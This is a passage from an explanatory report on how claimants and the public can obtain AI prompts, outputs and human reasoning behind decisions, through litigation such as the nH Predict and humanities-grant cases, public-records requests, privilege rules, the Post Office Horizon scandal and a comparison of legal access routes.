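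UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies that nH Predict decides anything. The program uses past cases to estimate how long a patient will stay and what help they will need afterwards. The roughly 1,500 care coordinators who review ongoing stays use it for planning and may approve care, but only the 122 or so medical directors, who are doctors, can refuse it. The insurer says the directors do so without relying on the program.

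Even on this account, nH Predict could influence refusals. Coordinators use it to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care, and they can refer doubtful cases to a medical director. The prediction might therefore affect when a doctor considers a refusal, even if the doctor never looked at it.

By February 2026, UnitedHealth had handed over more than 5,500 documents, totaling nearly 55,000 pages. The patients wanted more, and *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) lists the requests they asked the court to enforce. On 9 March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota granted part of the motion (*Order*, 2026).

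| What the patients wanted | What the court ordered | What the court refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claims policies and training | Documents since January 2017 on nursing facilities | Documents on types of facility where the company doesn't use nH Predict |
| How nH Predict came about | Documents on its design, goals and use, and its developers' names | Its source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
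| Financial records | Documents on buying naviHealth, the subsidiary that uses the program, to handle these claims, and on expected savings | The group's overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Records of government investigations into AI in these claims | Internal investigations into other algorithms and AI tools |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and disciplinary records of coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
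| Internal oversight | The AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| Who decided | Names and contact details of staff involved in ending cover for 300 patients | The names for every patient in the proposed class |

The order gave the patients evidence about the people involved (their names, training and incentives) but not the program's code, which is nearly the reverse of what a European access request produces. The court saw no need for the code because the remaining claims concern a promise about who would decide. A patient who alleged that nH Predict was inaccurate might have a much better argument for obtaining the code.

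The court allowed requests for records going back to 2017, before the insurer used the program, so the patients could look for changes in the insurer's practices. It cited a Senate investigation which found that the insurer's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it adopted naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That comparison alone can't isolate the program's effect, because naviHealth's staff arrived at the same time. The incentive and training records might help separate the program's effect from the staff's.

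Discovery is slow. The patients needed more than two years to get this order, and the court's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) later gave UnitedHealth until 20 May to finish complying with parts of the discovery order. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The court has not decided whether nH Predict replaced the doctors.

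### The humanities grants

A lawsuit over American humanities grants produced more direct evidence of how people had used AI. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and the Authors Guild sued, and through discovery they obtained the prompt that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump, had used to screen grants with ChatGPT.

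The prompt asked ChatGPT whether each grant description related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion, and required an answer of under 120 characters. ChatGPT answered yes for a grant that would have paid for a museum's new heating and ventilation system. The plaintiffs also obtained a spreadsheet of the answers, and their lawyers questioned two DOGE staff members under oath. In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the grant cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them.

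The prompt is evidence of both what the people wanted to know and what the system produced. Someone who asks whether a project relates "at all" to a topic has chosen a very low threshold, and an instruction to answer in a sentence leaves the system little room to express doubt or give context. The testimony could then cover what the staff did with the answers, which no log could show.

The plaintiffs might have got none of this in an ordinary challenge to a government decision. American courts usually review such decisions using a record that the agency compiles, and an agency may not think to include its prompts.

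### Asking for officials' prompts

People can sometimes get prompts without suing. In March 2025, *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain ChatGPT prompts written by Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. His questions included why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. His department released the prompts he had written in his official role.

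In Washington State, the broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX obtained thousands of pages of chatbot conversations from the cities of Everett and Bellingham. The state's public records law covers writing that concerns the conduct of government and that an agency prepares, uses or keeps, regardless of the software that produced it. Cascade PBS reported that one Bellingham employee had asked ChatGPT to write requirements for a software contract that would exclude a particular company. Without the employee's prompt, the records might have shown only ordinary-looking requirements.

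Anyone can make a freedom of information request, usually without giving a reason, but the laws mostly cover public bodies, so they don't help the loan applicant. If an official has stopped a parent's benefits, the parent could use one to ask which prompts the office uses in general. The parent would normally need an access request for information about their own case, because British freedom of information law exempts a person's own data.

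The most revealing prompts may also be the easiest to withhold. If an American federal official asks a chatbot, "Is this enough to refuse the claim?", the agency could argue that the question was part of its deliberations before a decision, and that federal law lets it keep those deliberations confidential. If the official used a personal account or deleted the conversation, the agency may have nothing to release.

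Legal privilege, which protects communications with lawyers and preparation for lawsuits, can also block access to records. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that it did not protect documents a defendant had made with the chatbot Claude on his own initiative, even though he later gave them to his lawyers. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California court did protect prompts that lawyers had written to prepare their case. Under these rulings, what an officer types while deciding on the loan is probably not privileged, because the officer is doing ordinary business. A prompt that the bank's lawyer writes after the applicant complains may well be privileged.

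### When courts trust the computer

A claimant who gets the records may still have to argue about whether they are accurate. Until 2000, prosecutors in England had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise.

In the Post Office scandal, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices. The convictions took place between 1999 and 2015, after the Horizon accounting system recorded money as missing from their branches. Many said the computer was wrong. To rebut the legal presumption that it was working properly, they needed evidence of faults, but the Post Office and Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of known bugs and often failed to disclose them. In 2019 the High Court found that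 bugs in Horizon could have caused the apparent losses. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

The presumption's share of the blame is debatable. Defendants could always challenge it, and the Court of Appeal's criticism focused on the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose. But the presumption made those failures more damaging, because defendants who couldn't point to a specific fault had little else to rely on. In *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021), Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed that anyone relying on a computer's records should first have to disclose its known errors and how they manage changes and security.

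Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. It asked only about criminal cases, so a resulting reform might not affect civil claims like the applicant's.

In the loan case, the presumption could hurt the officer more than the applicant. Suppose the officer says they read the letter, but the bank's log shows that nobody opened it. A court might presume the log was right, and the officer would have to find evidence of a fault in software the employer controls, much as the people who ran post offices had to. An officer who could be disciplined because of a log therefore needs a right to its error history too.

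When a court presumes that the scoring system was working properly, it presumes only that the system turned the data into an estimate as its designers intended. The system did so in this case, but the debt was still false.

### The routes compared

| Route | Who may ask, and whom | Main limits | Does it reach the system's output? | Does it reach the person's reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access request (GDPR Article 15) | Anyone, from an organisation that holds their data | Trade secrets, other people's rights, and no duty to create records | Yes, if the organisation kept it | Only what the person wrote down about the applicant |
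| Explanation of an automated decision (GDPR Articles 15 and 22) | The person affected, from the lender or scoring agency | The decision must be solely automated, or the lender must draw strongly on the score | Yes, with an explanation | No |
| UK safeguards (Articles 22A to 22D) | The person affected, from the organisation that decided | No right if human involvement was meaningful | Partly, through information about the decision | No, though a new person can look at the case |
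| EU Consumer Credit Directive | A borrower, from the lender | National law must implement it | Yes, with an explanation | Partly, through the explanation and review |
| AI Act Article 86 | The person affected, from the deployer | Probably unusable for credit before December 2027, and many older systems are exempt | Yes, as an explanation of the system's role | Possibly, as a "main element" of the decision |
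| Financial Ombudsman Service (UK) | A customer complains, and the ombudsman asks the firm | The ombudsman chooses what to request | Yes | Yes, if the ombudsman asks |
| Disclosure or discovery | A party to a lawsuit, from the other side | Relevance, cost, delay and privilege | Yes, if relevant to the claim | Yes, including questions under oath in the United States |
| Public-records request | Anyone, from a public body | Doesn't cover most private companies, and deliberations may be exempt | Yes, if the body kept it | Sometimes, through the prompts |
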